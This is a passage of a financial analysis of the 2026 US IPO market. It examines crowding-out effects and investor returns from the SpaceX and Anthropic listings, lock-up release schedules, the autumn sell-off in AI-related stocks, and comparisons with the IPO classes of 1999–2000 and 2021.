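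*Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* (Lawrence Benveniste and colleagues, 2003) found that companies deciding whether to complete an IPO consider how other recent offerings have gone. A successful megadeal could therefore encourage more listings, and a failure such as Oura's could discourage them. Kennedy made a similar argument before Anthropic listed, telling Chittum that investors who make money on an IPO put it into later ones and that a success could help activity in 2027.

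The second quarter is the best evidence that SpaceX did not strongly crowd out other companies. SpaceX went public in June, and 18 other companies also went public that month, raising about $11.7 billion, according to S&P Global. Some of them had probably listed earlier than planned to avoid SpaceX, which would also have left fewer companies ready to list in July. Even so, investors bought their shares in the same month as the largest IPO on record.

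Some of the money for the megadeals also came from small investors, who rarely get shares in a small IPO. According to Grippi, they received 20% of SpaceX's offering and about 15% of Anthropic's, compared with a low single-digit percentage in past IPOs. Their shares accounted for roughly $27 billion of the two base deals. Grippi also credited foreign investors with helping the market absorb the record amount of new stock. But institutions still had to supply about $129 billion, nearly three times the proceeds of the entire 2025 IPO market.

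The timing also limits how much of the slowdown Anthropic can have caused. Oura and Holtec gave up in September, but Anthropic did not begin taking orders until November. Some funds may have been saving cash for it, but a fund with doubts about Oura's price had reason enough to stay out. Crowding out is a more convincing explanation for November, when Anthropic was selling its shares and Moynihan described companies that had chosen to wait.

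If those companies were only waiting, the number of IPOs should rise in early 2027. But they may face the same problem then, since OpenAI has put off its own IPO until that year.

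## Checking how buyers of the new shares fared

US IPO fundraising probably broke the annual record on July 15, the same day SpaceX stock first traded below its $135 offer price. The stock fell as low as $132.15 and closed at $135.27, according to Outlook Business. The drop didn't affect the record, because later share prices don't change how much a company raised.

### Choosing a starting price, a weighting and a benchmark

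The offer price is the right starting point for measuring the returns of clients who received shares from the underwriters. Everyone else has to buy on the exchange, where the first available price is that of the first trade. Studies of later returns usually start from the first closing price, which leaves out the first-day jump that most investors miss.

Whether investors who bought Anthropic's stock at the $83 IPO price had made or lost money depends on the date checked. The stock fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 and closed that day at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By December 4 it was back up to $91.88.

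| Starting price | Return to November 24 | Return to December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | −1% | +11% |
| First close, $97.17 | −16% | −5% |
| First trade, $111.50 | −27% | −18% |

On December 4, a fund that had received shares at the $83 offer price was up 11%, while a person who had bought at the first trade was down 18%. The fund's entire gain came that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the stock rose 10.98% on December 4, so it must have closed at about $82.79 the day before, just under the offer price.

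An average return across many IPOs also depends on how much weight each one gets. S&P Global found an average first-day return of 18.9% for the 74 operating companies that went public in the first half of 2026, up from 15.3% a year earlier. Swarmer, the small drone software company, rose more than 520% on its first day. If each company counts equally, Swarmer accounts for seven of the 18.9 percentage points, and the other 73 companies averaged about 12%.

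Weighting returns by money raised would nearly eliminate Swarmer's effect on the average, but SpaceX would then account for two-thirds of the weight. Bloomberg data cited by 杨 show a weighted average return of almost 16% for new US listings through late June, about twice the S&P 500's gain over the same period. That average mainly reflects the return to investors who bought SpaceX at $135.

The choice of benchmark matters most when one part of the market moves differently from the rest, as technology did in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A newly listed chip company that lost 15% in those two months would have trailed the S&P 500 but beaten the chip index.

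### First-day returns and later prices

S&P Global reported first-day gains of 19.2% for SpaceX and 68.1% for Cerebras. Renaissance Capital reported 13% for SK Hynix, and The Irish Times reported 17% for Anthropic (*Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). SpaceX's December price is from *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026).

| Stock | Offer price | First-day return | First close | Later price | Return from offer | Return from first close |
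|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $135 | 19% | About $161 | $132.01 on December 4 | −2% | −18% |
| SK Hynix | $149 | 13% | About $168 | About $168 on July 10, its first day | +13% | – |
| Cerebras | $185 | 68% | About $311 | Near $185 in late June | About 0% | About −40% |
| Anthropic | $83 | 17% | $97.17 | $91.88 on December 4 | +11% | −5% |

The SK Hynix price is five months older than the SpaceX and Anthropic prices and predates the autumn fall in chip stocks. A decline of 11.5% from their first close would bring the receipts back to their offer price. But a memory maker's shares may not have fallen with the rest of the chip industry, so we can't tell from the index alone whether buyers at $149 are still ahead.

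Cerebras had the largest first-day gain of the four but lost all of it within about a month. Its $185 offer price was the highest for any IPO since at least 2001. A high share price doesn't by itself mean a company is expensive, because a company can choose to have fewer shares at a higher price each.

Buyers who paid the offer price in the four IPOs had combined paper gains of about $40 billion at the first-day closing prices, nearly as much as all US IPOs raised in 2025. SpaceX accounted for $16.6 billion of this and Anthropic for $16.0 billion. The total is also a rough measure of how much more the companies might have raised, although nobody can know whether the banks could have sold that many shares at the higher prices.

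Investors who bought SpaceX and Anthropic shares at the offering prices, in proportion to the size of the two completed deals, and kept them were up 4.5% on December 4. The same shares bought at the first-day closing prices were down 11.5%. Small investors received a larger part of these offerings than they do in most IPOs, so more of them got the better return.

Among smaller companies that went public in the first half, health care stocks rose 27.7% on average on their first day, led by Veradermics (122.1%) and Hemab (88.9%). Technology stocks averaged 44.5%, but that figure includes Swarmer.

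### How lock-ups add to the shares on sale

According to Fortune (2026), a lock-up keeps insiders from selling just before a bad quarter and reassures new buyers that the people who know the company best are staying. When the lock-up ends, many more shares can trade, but the company issues no new ones, so each shareholder still owns the same fraction of the company.

SpaceX has an unusually large overhang of shares that existing holders could sell later. Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance said in Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* that SpaceX sold about 5% of the company in its IPO, compared with about 20% for an average IPO. He also called SpaceX's series of lock-up releases the longest Renaissance had seen.

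SpaceX's June 3 prospectus sorts the existing shares into three groups. Most employees and early investors hold shares in a pool of about 4.7 billion, which can be sold in stages over 180 days. Several large holders agreed to keep certain shares until as late as summer 2027, and Musk agreed to sell nothing for 366 days. The dates below are counted from June 11, when SpaceX priced the offering.

| Date | Shares released |
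|---|---|
| August 6, 2026, after second-quarter results | 20% of the 180-day pool |
| August 20, September 9 and 24, October 9 and 24 | 7% of the pool each time |
| October 22, after third-quarter results | 28% of the pool |
| December 8, after the close | The remaining 17% of the pool |
| Early 2027 to summer 2027, in six steps | The large holders' shares |
| Mid-June 2027 | All of Musk's shares |

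The schedule also allowed holders in the 180-day pool to sell another 10% of their shares in August if the stock closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of ten trading days. It closed below the $135 offer price on all ten. As a result, the December release is larger, at up to 797.6 million shares instead of 328.4 million, according to Carter. Those figures are consistent with the prospectus, since they are 17% and 7% of the same pool.

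SpaceX reserved up to 5% of the offering for employees and executives' contacts. Those shares had no lock-up, so the buyers could sell them on the first day.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that the tradable portion of the company would rise from about 4% at listing to almost 40% by day 180, and to 98% in June 2027, when Musk's stake of roughly 49% becomes tradable all at once. Musk has no plans to sell, according to Morningstar.

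Spreading out the releases is meant to avoid a single wave of selling. Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that it was "probably better for the market" not to have a single large release. The drawback is that investors spend a year waiting for the next batch.

### What SpaceX's stock did around the releases

SpaceX stock reached its highest close, $211.39, on June 16, two trading days after its first close. By the week before the company's August results, it had fallen to a low of about $111. Nicolas Owens, who covers the company at Morningstar, thought much of the slump could have come from investors anticipating the lock-up releases. That is plausible, because the dates were public and anyone who expected the price to drop on August 6 had a reason to sell in July. Owens also believed the stock was overvalued, which would explain a decline even if there had been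 no lock-up.

About 912 million shares came free on August 6, more than the company had sold in its IPO. The stock rose 6.1% that day, and more than 255 million shares changed hands, about four times the recent average, according to Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026). Investors also seemed to like SpaceX's announcement of an AI chip factory in Texas. Some sellers had found buyers beforehand. Fortune (2026) described a single trade of roughly 7 million shares at the opening bell, arranged overnight at about $107 each, so that block never weighed on ordinary trading. (Fortune also put the newly free shares at about 20% of the company. They were 20% of the 180-day pool and about 7% of the company.)

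The October release went worse, with the stock falling about 9% on October 22, when about 1.3 billion shares became free to trade. SpaceX had just reported its first profitable quarter as a public company. About 197 million shares traded that day, so at least 85% of the newly released shares were not traded on the exchange.

Two releases with opposite results are too few to show how a lock-up expiry affects the price, especially since there was other company news around both. From August 6 to December 4, lock-ups ended on about 3.9 billion shares, six times the number sold in the IPO. The stock still rose from about $115 to $132.01 over that period, so the extra supply did not prevent a recovery, though it may have made it smaller.

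The release on December 8 covers shares worth about $105 billion at the December 4 price, more than SpaceX raised from the public. Selling all of them would take more than eight days at normal trading volume.

Index funds will buy some of the new supply. Most indexes weight a company by the value of its freely traded shares, so SpaceX's weight rises as lock-ups end, even if its price doesn't change. The Invesco QQQ Trust, which follows the Nasdaq-100, held 39.7 million SpaceX shares on July 22. If the number of freely traded shares tripled, the fund would need roughly 80 million more, less than a tenth of the number that became tradable on August 6 alone. Other index funds would buy too, but Owens expected supply to exceed their demand.

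Anthropic's buyers face a similar overhang of locked-up shares, because the company sold only about 6% of itself. A customary 180-day lock-up from its November 18 pricing would run until May 17, 2027, though any early releases like SpaceX's would let some holders sell sooner. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). That must mean 30% of the freely traded shares, since the other 94% of the company was not for sale in the IPO. Buying on that scale supports the price now, but the funds can't repeat it when the locked-up shares reach the market.

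### The autumn fall in AI-related shares

The Renaissance IPO Index tracks newly public companies and weights them by market value. On July 9 it was up 27.5% for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 10.9%. By September 8 its gain had shrunk to 15.0%, still ahead of the S&P 500, according to Renaissance Capital. The index lost almost 10% in those two months, before the worst of the fall in AI-related shares.

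That decline came in several steps. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Anthropic began trading two weeks later, while the market was still falling. Its stock fell about 10% on its second day, as the large technology and chip companies also fell.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) describes the next big drop, on December 4. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target. Technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78, slightly below its November 5 close.

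Anthropic rose 11% on the same day. Investors may have concluded that OpenAI's customers were moving to its main competitor, though one day's trading can't confirm that. The rise shows that AI-related shares don't all move together, even in a sell-off that started with an AI company.

The Renaissance index was badly placed for this autumn. In July, the largest holdings of the fund that tracks it included CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the chip company Astera Labs. CoreWeave fell 12.23% on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297.07, about 7% above where it ended 2025. A fall of about 7% from the IPO index's September level would have erased its lead over the S&P 500 for the year. The IPO index had fallen by more than that over the summer. The 15.0% is best treated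 as a September figure, not as what owners of new stocks earned in 2026.

The index is also a poor measure of the 2026 IPOs because it keeps companies for several years. It includes CoreWeave, for example, which went public in 2025.

### How the classes of 1999–2000 and 2021 did

First-day returns were much higher in the earlier booms, averaging 71% in 1999, 56% in 2000 and 32% in 2021 by Ritter's count. The 18.9% average for the first half of 2026 is close to the average since 1980, and would be well below it without Swarmer. Investors were evidently less willing than in 1999 to pay any price for a new stock.

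Investors who bought the IPOs of 1999 and 2000 at the first closing price lost roughly half their money on average over the next three years, according to Ritter's data. The whole market also fell heavily over the same period, so only part of the loss came from buying newly listed companies rather than established ones.

The difference was easier to see after 2021. The fund that tracks the Renaissance index lost about 57% in 2022, while the S&P 500 lost 18%. Rivian, the largest IPO of 2021, sold its shares at $78. They were worth about $18 at the end of 2022 and about $13 at the end of 2024. An investor in the S&P 500 made almost 30% from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024, including dividends.

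In Ritter's long-run data, the weak returns after an IPO are concentrated among companies that had small sales when they went public, which is one good reason to expect better from the largest stocks of 2026. Rivian had almost no sales, whereas SpaceX and Anthropic each had revenue in the tens of billions of dollars a year by the autumn. But returns also depend on the price buyers pay. Relative to sales, Anthropic's offer price was somewhat above that of the typical technology IPO of 2000, and SpaceX's was about three times the 2000 level. Carter calculated that, at the December 4 price, SpaceX was worth almost 85 times the yearly after-tax profit it would make if it met its own revenue forecast at its current margin.

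It is too early to compare returns over the same length of time. SpaceX won't have a one-year return until June 2027, and Anthropic won't have one until November 2027. Three-year returns for the 2026 IPOs won't be available until 2029. Any average weighted by size will also depend mostly on these two companies, which raised 77% of the year's money by Dealogic's count. So far, people who bought either stock at its first-day closing price were losing money in early December.

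Six months after a large IPO is a particularly bad time to judge it. Facebook was more than 40% below its offer price when its lock-up ended in 2012 but later recovered, according to Morningstar's *How SpaceX’s Tiered Lockup Aims to Help Post-IPO Trading*. Rivian was also far below its offer price six months after its IPO, and was even lower after three years.
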